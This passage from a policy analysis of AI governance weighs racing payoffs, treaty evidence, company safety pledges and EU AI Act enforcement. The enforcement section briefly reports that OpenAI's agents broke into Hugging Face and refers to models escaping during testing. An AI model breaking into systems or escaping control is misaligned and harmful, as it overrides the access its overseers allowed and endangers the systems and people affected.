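| Restraint and cooperation reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

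In the first two rows, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the third, racing and restraint are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race. Only in the last row is restraint the better response to restraint. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival also holds back is above one in three. The authors warn that only the order of the numbers means much, so this fraction is just an illustration.

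The conclusion therefore depends on the last step. The higher payoff assumes that states can reduce the dangers together, which requires them to detect and punish cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that there are few concrete proposals for strong enough enforcement, and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They also consider deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects. They think this could buy time but not halt progress permanently, because algorithms and hardware would keep improving. Their view agrees with the doubts of Barnett and Rendall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote *Triple Risk*, with a third author.

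Their argument that the winner may not dominate is also relevant to the commitment problem. They suggest that AI may improve in many small steps, in which case dominance would require a long lead. They also judge that companies cannot yet keep out the best-equipped spies, so rivals could shorten the lead by stealing a model. The shift in power might then be small enough for a deal to survive. But stolen models also reach people whom export controls were meant to exclude. Easier spread of AI therefore gives a state less reason to fear one dominant rival but makes a limit harder to enforce.

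Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. In 2025 they saw that governments were investing little in frontier AI and that researchers were still moving between countries, neither of which suggested an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view of China in 2026, but relied on China's public statements and actions.

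### What would change each side's mind

McBride and Thierer could accept a binding agreement without trusting China if they stopped assuming that monitoring requires access nobody will grant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would have to reconsider if a rival were going to race whatever others did, or if nobody found a workable way to detect and punish cheating. Supporters of a lasting limit on computation have to assume that dangerous models will keep requiring large, visible data centres. People who think such limits must fail are assuming that restrictions on research cannot slow algorithmic progress enough to keep the limits working.

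Disagreements about values remain, such as how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to stay ahead. But much of the dispute between the four positions turns on factual questions:

1. Do developers change their conduct because of promises without penalties? The case for broad voluntary agreement assumes that many do, while supporters of a club expect the most expensive promises to fail.
2. Does the threat of exclusion from a market make developers safer, or do they leave the market or offer it a different product? A club that relies on its customers needs the threat to work.
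3. Does withholding chips win concessions before the target finds or builds substitutes? A club of suppliers depends on this, and an American bargain with China may too.
4. Will governments apply safety conditions to models that they want for themselves? Exemptions for armed forces could weaken both a club and a bilateral agreement.
5. Can states detect a serious breach early enough to respond, without access that the other side would refuse? McBride and Thierer think not, whereas a binding US-China agreement would require it.
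6. Do leaders in Washington and Beijing prefer mutual restraint to an attempt to win? Supporters of a bilateral deal think they do or could come to, while advocates of racing expect at least one side to cheat.
7. Would a short lead in AI give one state lasting dominance? If it would, the commitment problem threatens even a bargain that both powers want.
8. How fast is the computation needed for a dangerous model falling, and can governments slow the decline? The answer determines how long any leverage based on chips can last.

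## Whether pledges without penalties change behaviour

The case for broad voluntary agreement depends on promises changing behaviour even when nobody punishes a breach. Developers have made such promises about AI safety only since 2023. States have made treaty commitments for much longer, and many of those treaties also carry no penalty.

### The record of treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve their aims. Trager and colleagues relied on it when they argued for enforcement through trade. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that his team spent ten years on the study and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations. Only about 82 of these gave their results in enough detail to combine. The combined analysis covered 53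 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with team member Mathieu Poirier.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. For these other fields, they compared four features that negotiators can include: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results.

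The failure to find an effect from oversight and transparency is a problem for Chayes and Chayes, whose method relies on both. But it does not show that there is no effect, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that some of these treaties have had too little rigorous study.

The analysis also does not show how large a treaty's effect is. The evaluations measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). A 2 percent improvement with a standard error of 1 and a 10 percent improvement with a standard error of 5 both have a Z-statistic of 2. The pooled figures show how strong the evidence is for an effect in one direction, but nobody can convert them into lives saved or tonnes of pollution avoided.

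Some individual results also need careful interpretation. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record in the study, with poorer human rights practices, no gains in health and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that a breach will have few consequences for them. However, almost every country joined this convention within a few years, leaving few non-members for comparison. One measure was also a rating based on Amnesty International's reports. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors have become stricter over time, so a government whose conduct stays the same can appear to get worse. Stricter monitoring might therefore help explain the poorer human rights results, but it would not explain the rise in child labour.

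Trade treaties worked whether or not they contained an enforcement mechanism, Poirier told Nautilus. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, which combined 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, likewise found that the WTO and its predecessor increased trade on average, although the estimates differed widely and some found a decrease. But trade treaties hardly need written penalties, because a country can answer a partner's broken promise with a tariff of its own. The public, which received many of the AI developers' promises, has no similar way to respond when a company skips a safety test, so the success of trade treaties doesn't show that AI pledges work without penalties.

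Treaties negotiated in smaller forums did better, and Poirier mentioned groups of fewer than about five countries. He and Hoffman call this evidence suggestive. They think large negotiations may weaken a text because more countries have to accept it. Small groups may also do well because their members already agree.

The other finding supports the broad approach. Studies found larger effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the negotiations themselves may change conduct, by bringing officials together and attracting attention. If so, an AI summit could do some good even if it produces a weak text. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties after deciding to change.

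A voluntary code from the World Health Organization (WHO) resembles the AI pledges more closely than most treaties do. The WHO's members adopted it in 2010 to discourage rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from poor countries that were short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that most of the well-placed people questioned in four high-income countries said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. Researchers heard much the same eleven months after the code's adoption and again after four years. Chayes and Chayes warned against judging an agreement too early, but three more years made little difference here. The evidence is limited to four countries and to what informed people believed had caused their governments' policies.

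### Human rights terms with and without trade penalties

Trade agreements allow a more direct test of leverage, because some let a party withdraw trade benefits from a partner that abuses human rights, while others mention human rights but attach no penalty. The EU, for example, can suspend benefits under its agreements with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries.

In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied whether international agreements reduced government repression, such as torture, political killings and imprisonment, using data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002. She compared "hard" agreements, which made benefits depend on respect for human rights, with "soft" agreements, which did not, and with ordinary human rights treaties. States in hard agreements often became less repressive, while soft agreements and human rights treaties brought no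 systematic improvement. She concluded that hard agreements worked by coercion, because they gave governments a material reason to make reforms they would otherwise have avoided.

If she is right, the penalty made the difference, because both kinds of agreement contained a promise. But states choose which agreements to sign, and a government that already intends to treat its citizens better has less to fear from a hard agreement and is more likely to sign one. Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt examined this possibility in 2013 by comparing states that were similar before they joined. Once they accounted for this choice, they no longer found that hard terms reduced repression.

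A later analysis in World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements* likewise found no sign that unenforceable terms on labour standards or civil rights had any effect. Enforceable terms did no better, and the only significant relationship was a decline in workers' representation under agreements that did not involve the EU.

The evidence that unenforced promises do little is therefore more consistent than the evidence that enforceable ones work. One possible reason is that governments seldom use their written penalties, which keeps the chance of punishment (p in the earlier formula) close to zero.

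### How developers scored on their White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

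OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent). Anthropic scored 80 percent and Google 77 percent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months earlier. The average was 53 percent.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 55% |
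| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The highest average score, for marking audio and image content, is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full credit. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent, which is still higher than the average for any other promise.

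Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In the paper's text, eleven companies scored zero for protecting them, and the average was 17 percent. The paper also gives the average as 22.9 percent, because Palantir scores zero in the text but full marks in the tables. Either average is the lowest for any of the eight pledges. The low scores may partly reflect secrecy, since describing defences in detail could help a thief.

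The companies did best on the commitments that suited their business. Every company published information about what its models could do, which buyers want to know anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly, and only those two had tested for every danger listed in the commitments.

Vague wording made scoring difficult throughout. Two of the researchers scored each company separately and disagreed on 117 of 480 judgments, which the whole team then settled. The companies had promised to protect children, for instance, and Meta received the point because it worked with child protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues doubted whether promises this general meant much.

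The wording also limited which models the promises covered. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made promises about models more powerful than any then on the market, while the eight that signed in September made promises about models more powerful than each company's own best model. A company in the first group that never released a model more powerful than the leading ones of July 2023 could therefore ignore most of the commitments without breaking them.

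### Why a good score does not show that a pledge worked

Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, which can understate or overstate what a company actually does. A company may protect its model weights well and publish nothing about it, or publish a fine description of a programme that hardly exists. The researchers acknowledged the first problem and noted that, apart from the promise to report publicly, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence of what they did.

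Even a perfect record of companies' conduct would not show what caused it. Estimating the pledge's effect requires comparing the change in signers' scores with the change among similar companies that never signed. The average company satisfied 16 of the 30 questions. Suppose the same companies would have satisfied 12 in June 2023, before anyone signed. If similar non-signers went from 8 to 12 over the same period, perhaps because customers everywhere had begun to ask about safety, the best estimate of the pledge's effect would be zero. If the non-signers had risen by only 1, the estimate would be 3. Wang and colleagues had neither the earlier scores nor the comparison group. Comparable non-signers are scarce, although xAI and Mistral signed at Seoul and not at the White House.

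The scores suggest that the kind of company mattered a good deal. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the rest. The early signatories had only two months' more time, and Wang and colleagues suspected that these companies' business practices had simply been closer to the commitments.

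Researchers have made the missing comparison in the chemical industry. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies created a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. For years it had no outside inspections and did not expel members that ignored it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Membership may have protected dirtier companies from pressure to improve.

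Chemical plants report their emissions to the US government every year, so researchers could check what the companies did without relying on their public claims. No equivalent reports existed for AI developers when they signed the White House commitments.

### The Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments give better evidence that a pledge changed behaviour, at least for the easiest promise, publishing a safety framework, because they set a deadline. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, ten of them among the original sixteen signatories. Three of the ten had published before the Seoul summit. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Emirati company G42 and xAI all published in the first eleven days of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit that served as the deadline. Five companies would be unlikely to choose the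 same fortnight by chance. The pledge probably affected when they published, and some might not have published at all without it.

The other six signatories, among them IBM, Mistral and Samsung, were missing from METR's list and faced no penalty. xAI had published only a draft covering unspecified future models, and said it would finish the document within three months. In May, the Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline. The group had no leverage over xAI beyond bad publicity. xAI published a final version in August.

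Other Seoul promises have no date, which makes a breach hard to establish. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish details of its safety tests until weeks later. In August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The commitments include public transparency but do not specify that it must come before release, so both sides could defend their reading.

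Companies that signed at Seoul also did not always have better safety practices than those that did not. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers on safety. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, while Zhipu, which had signed at Seoul, and DeepSeek, which had not, both got an F. One pair of companies is weak evidence, and the institute campaigns for much stricter limits than any developer has accepted. But unlike a comparison among signatories, this one includes a company that made no promise.

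### Anthropic's promise to pause

There is much less evidence on whether companies keep the harder promise to stop work on a dangerous model. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, when its safety framework committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if their abilities outran its safeguards.

Anthropic's written safety policy affected some of its decisions. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with tighter security and extra filters, as the policy required for that level of risk. Anthropic might have taken some of these steps anyway, but because of the policy, staff knew in advance which safeguards they would need.

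Anthropic's promise to pause was less binding than many people assumed. From October 2024, its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would publicly admit the risk and press the American government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

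Suppose that a developer which pauses alone loses 10 in sales and gains only 1 in safety, because its rival builds the dangerous model regardless. It ends up 9 worse off. If both pause, neither loses customers to the other, so each loses only 2 in sales and gains 6 in safety, ending up 4 better off. A developer with these payoffs would be glad to pause with its rival but would refuse to pause alone, and its refusal would not show that it had stopped caring about safety.

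A conditional promise fits this situation better than an unconditional one because it spares the developer the loss of 9. The rival also learns that it cannot carry on alone and take the customers of a company that has stopped. But if both developers promise to pause only if the other does, they keep their word whether both pause or both carry on. Conditional promises can therefore produce perfect compliance without changing anyone's conduct, unless somebody pauses first or an outside event obliges them all to stop together.

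Anthropic's condition is even harder to meet because it requires a significant lead. Only one developer can lead at a time, and if the top companies are close together, none of them has a significant lead. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has one. OpenAI adopted a similar condition in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

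Such conditions are difficult to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the threshold. That promise makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. However, the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and Anthropic published its new policy, so an outsider would struggle to call this a breach. The change did show that a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome, and a company that does so before breaking the promise will not appear on a list of violators.

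### Promises that rivals match

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged that his company would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

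This exchange avoided the stalemate described above because Anthropic went first. It could do so because admitting evaluators takes staff time and risks leaks but does not stop a company from selling its models. The second step would require developers to slow down, and Anthropic did not offer to do so alone. Matching may therefore spread safeguards that require small sacrifices among rivals much more easily than those that require large ones.

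OpenAI would soon find out if Anthropic had no evaluators, but it would find it much harder to learn whether Anthropic's evaluators could see the most dangerous models or publish their findings without permission. If either company suspected the other of restricting its evaluators' access, it might reduce access for its own, and neither would have openly broken its pledge. The evaluators could prevent this by publishing the terms of their access.

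Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord together on 29 September, so none had to fear taking on its commitments while its rivals did not. Each promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has appointed an auditor and set up a committee, but it is harder for them to judge the quality of the audit. Unless somebody sets a standard for the work, a company can keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor. Financial audits of listed companies have such standards, and regulators can punish auditors who ignore them.

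Both promises are too recent to have much of a track record. Trump said at the signing that he would name someone to oversee the accord, the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. If Clayton's duties include the accord, he will be able to ask companies for their audits but not to penalise them under it. The first useful evidence will be whether each company names its auditor and evaluators, what access they receive, and whether a company ever delays a model because of their findings.

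### Which failures leverage could fix

Pledges have failed for several separate reasons, and a threat would not have helped with all of them.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | The White House commitments did not say what a company had to do to protect children | A definition of what counts as keeping the promise |
| No monitor | Outsiders could not tell whether companies protected their model weights | An inspector with access |
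| No penalty | xAI finished its framework three months late and lost nothing | A fine, or the loss of customers or contracts |
| Competitive pressure | Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause | The same limit on its rivals |
| Action already planned | Three developers had published frameworks before Seoul | A more demanding promise |

Leverage can supply the penalty that a pledge lacks. It can also relieve competitive pressure, but only if it applies to rivals too. If a government threatened to fine only Anthropic for failing to pause, it would worsen the company's position and leave a competitor to build the dangerous model. Downs and his co-authors expected more demanding promises to need heavier penalties, and competition between developers is a reason to apply those penalties to all of them at once.

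Even a large fine will have little effect if a pledge is so vague that a company can defend almost any conduct as compliance, because an honest judge will rarely find a breach. Penalties also add little when a pledge only requires what everyone already does. The EU has attached fines to duties that overlap with these pledges, but whoever enforces them will still have to decide what a company must show and who may check it.

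## Whether rules on entering a market change what developers do

The EU's AI Act sets duties that developers must meet to sell a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Unlike the Seoul and White House promises, the Act carries penalties for breaches. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026, so the evidence on enforcement covers only a few months.

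### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test these models, reduce the risk of large-scale harms such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers.

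A developer can launch a model without the prior approval that a drug company needs to sell a medicine. The AI Office acts after the launch, by demanding documents or testing the model. If a test gives serious grounds for concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*, which reproduces that part of the Act. During discussions with the Commission, a developer may offer voluntary commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding.

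The Act states many duties in general terms, so a developer has to work out what evidence will satisfy the AI Office. Signing the code of practice makes this easier. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers get if they show compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

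### How much a developer could lose

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage is the higher amount for developers with a turnover above €500 million, which includes all the largest ones.

OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). A maximum fine of 3% of that would be $600 million. The actual maximum is probably lower, because annualised revenue projects a recent month over a whole year and OpenAI was growing fast. Under the compliance condition p × L ≥ G, a $600 million fine would outweigh the $150 million saved by neglecting a duty only if the chance of punishment were at least 0.25.

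Losing access to the EU market could cost a developer much more than the maximum fine. Suppose, for illustration, that the EU provides 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. A year's exclusion would then cost OpenAI $4 billion in sales, and about eight weeks' exclusion would cost as much as the maximum fine. A year's exclusion would cost a developer more in sales than the maximum fine if the EU provides more than 3 percent of its revenue. The loss of profit would be smaller than the loss of sales, since the developer would no longer have to pay for the computing power that serves EU customers.

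For Google, by contrast, the fine may well exceed what the company earns from selling its Gemini models in Europe. The fine depends on the turnover of the whole corporate group, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, most of it from advertising. Three percent of that total is $10.5 billion.

The Commission is unlikely to impose either penalty in full for a minor breach, since the Act requires fines to be proportionate and a court can reduce them. Excluding a popular model would also hurt European businesses that have built products on it, so a developer may doubt that the Commission would exclude it.

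### Who signed, and what they changed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

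Most of the leading signatories had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so those frameworks are not evidence that the code changed anything. xAI's framework, by contrast, was still overdue on 31 July, when the company said it would sign the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Act's duties began on 2 August, and xAI published the finished framework that month. It may have been about to finish anyway, but the timing suits the EU rules as a cause better than the Midas Project's criticism in May.

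Developers had to publish summaries of their training data for a year before the Commission could fine them for failing to, which gives a rough test of what enforcement adds. During that year, many gave sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A legal duty that nobody could yet enforce seems to have worked little better than a pledge. If these developers now publish proper summaries, the most likely reason will be the Commission's new powers.

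### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Until then its supervision had been very cooperative, according to Mätzler, whose law firm represents developers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than thirty companies received questions about copyright. The Commission chose companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal enquiries.

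The Commission also sent questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring it. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

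The requests came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other developers had similar incidents. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said both had answered the earlier questions and reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press.

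Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the new questions covered how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. If the Commission publishes the answers, they could be the best evidence so far of what developers have changed. Developers are clearly giving the Commission information that the White House commitments never required them to disclose, but nobody outside the Commission can yet tell whether they have also made their models safer.

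By late November the Commission had announced no fine or restriction under these powers. An open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged it to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The delay is only weak evidence that the Commission is timid, because it took thirteen months to fine Apple and Meta after it opened cases against them under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on dominant online platforms. Draft rules would also give it five years to impose a fine under the AI Act, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

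The AI Office has only about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks that is far too few. It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because they happened while developers were testing models and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even on that reading, a developer could use a dangerous model inside its own company without any obligation to the EU until something went wrong. Threatening to keep the model out of Europe would have little effect on a developer that had no plans to sell it.

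Experience with the Digital Markets Act suggests that fines can change a product. The Commission fined Google €890 million under the Act in July 2026. In September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its other services, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But Google already sold advertising alongside those results, and outsiders can check a change in layout more easily than the quality of a safety test.

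### Complying, evading or leaving

*AI regulation: Competition, arbitrage and regulatory capture* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) models the choices a developer faces as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still selling to customers in the country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

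Google Books shows how companies can evade a market's rules. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allows "fair use", and then offered the service to Europeans. Scanning the books in Europe might have broken European law. Evasion is usually easier for digital services than for cars, which customs officers can stop at a port.

The article describes these choices without numbers, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose that selling in Europe is worth 100 to a developer before compliance costs. Moving the regulated work abroad costs 20, and a developer caught evading the rules loses 100. If the chance of being caught is 0.25, the expected loss is 25, and evasion is worth 100 − 20 − 25 = 55.

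- If compliance costs 30, complying is worth 70 and the developer complies.
- If compliance costs 50, complying is worth only 50, so the developer evades.
- If the government then extends its law abroad and the chance of punishment rises to 0.9, evasion is worth −10. The developer goes back to complying, which is still worth 50.
- If compliance costs more than 100, the developer does best to leave.

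The AI Act already takes the third step, since it applies to developers outside the EU whose models reach the European market. Training a model in California therefore does not exempt a developer from its safety duties. Lancieri and colleagues note, however, that it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU.

When governments compete, a country may offer lax rules to attract companies and leave its neighbours with the harm, as Ireland did when it courted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. Governments may also refuse to follow each other's rules for reasons of national security. Lancieri and colleagues expect the result to depend on how far governments disagree and on how much companies gain from selling the same product everywhere. Governments that disagree mildly may keep separate local rules or agree on common ones, but strong disagreement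 may split the market, and some companies will then leave parts of it.

### When one standard is cheaper than two

Companies sometimes adopt one government's strict rule worldwide without any agreement between governments. Researchers call this the Brussels effect because the rule often comes from the EU. A single standard is cheaper when a company would lose less by applying the European rule everywhere else than it would spend on maintaining a separate version for Europe. After the EU required phones to use USB-C charging ports, Apple put them in new iPhones worldwide. Making two kinds of phone would have been expensive, and other governments had no strong preference for Apple's old port.

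For AI, the comparison depends on the duty. A developer pays once to test a model for dangerous abilities and can use the results in every country. Protecting a model from theft is similar, because guarding the copies in European data centres achieves little if a thief can take the same model from an American one. In both cases E is small. But if the tests take four weeks, delaying the release worldwide means losing four weeks of sales everywhere, while delaying it only in Europe costs much less. Developers can also add a label or a filter for European users alone. EU rules are therefore more likely to affect how developers test and protect their models worldwide than to affect when they release them outside Europe.

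OpenAI made both regional and worldwide changes to ChatGPT in 2023, after Italy's data protection authority blocked the service. When it returned about four weeks later, OpenAI had added an age check for Italian users and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their personal data in training. During the same weeks, OpenAI let users worldwide turn off their chat history, which also kept new conversations out of training. The age check and the form were clearly responses to the authority, but OpenAI may have already planned the worldwide setting.

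The changes under the AI Act divide in a similar way. Incident reports and answers to the AI Office go only to Brussels, although the safety practices they describe may apply everywhere. xAI's framework is public and covers models that the company sells around the world.

Lancieri and colleagues predict no Brussels effect for AI, because governments care too much about leading the technology to accept foreign rules. American opposition to the EU's rules supports this prediction. But a developer can follow a European testing standard at home without its government's agreement, unless a law forbids it. The prediction is therefore more convincing for AI regulation as a whole than for testing and security, where following one standard everywhere is often cheaper than following several.

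### Pressure on the EU

Developers can put pressure on the EU by keeping products out of Europe. In 2024 both Apple and Meta withheld new AI models or features there, citing unpredictable regulation. Apple mainly blamed the Digital Markets Act and Meta mainly blamed uncertainty over data protection law, rather than the AI Act. By spring 2025 Apple had brought its AI features to European iPhones and Meta had launched its AI assistant in Europe, although the EU had amended neither law. These cases look more like delays than exits, and they provide little evidence of whether developers would leave to avoid the AI Act's safety duties.

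The American government has also applied pressure. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and in August he threatened to restrict chip exports to them. The effect on individual EU decisions is hard to see. The American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice in April 2025, but the Commission published the code in July. That September, according to press reports, the Commission delayed a €2.95 billion fine on Google for a few days after its trade commissioner raised concerns. It then imposed the fine. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including Mistral, that Washington might penalise in retaliation, but the Commission fined Google again the following July.

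The strongest candidate for a concession is the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties on "high-risk" AI systems. For systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, the duties will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

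The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025. Five days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that the EU could get lower steel and aluminium tariffs if it relaxed its digital rules. This attempt at issue linkage came too late to prompt the proposal, but Washington had been complaining for months, so American pressure may have contributed. There were also European reasons for the delay. The amendments cite the late arrival of technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

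The contents of the Omnibus also count against American pressure as the main cause. If Washington was bargaining for relief for its leading developers, it did not get much. The high-risk duties fall largely on employers, banks and manufacturers, many of them European. The duties on general-purpose models fall mainly on American developers, and the Commission began enforcing those on schedule. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

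The American government also has leverage because it controls what developers may export. American export-control orders delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model by months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A regulator cannot easily threaten to exclude a model that another government is already withholding.

### What a smaller market can demand

South Korea's economy is about a tenth the size of the EU's. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and, like the EU's law, applies to foreign companies that serve local users. These companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label realistic synthetic images, video and audio. Developers of the largest models may also have to identify and reduce risks, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. One criterion for these duties is training that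 takes more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so fewer models qualify.

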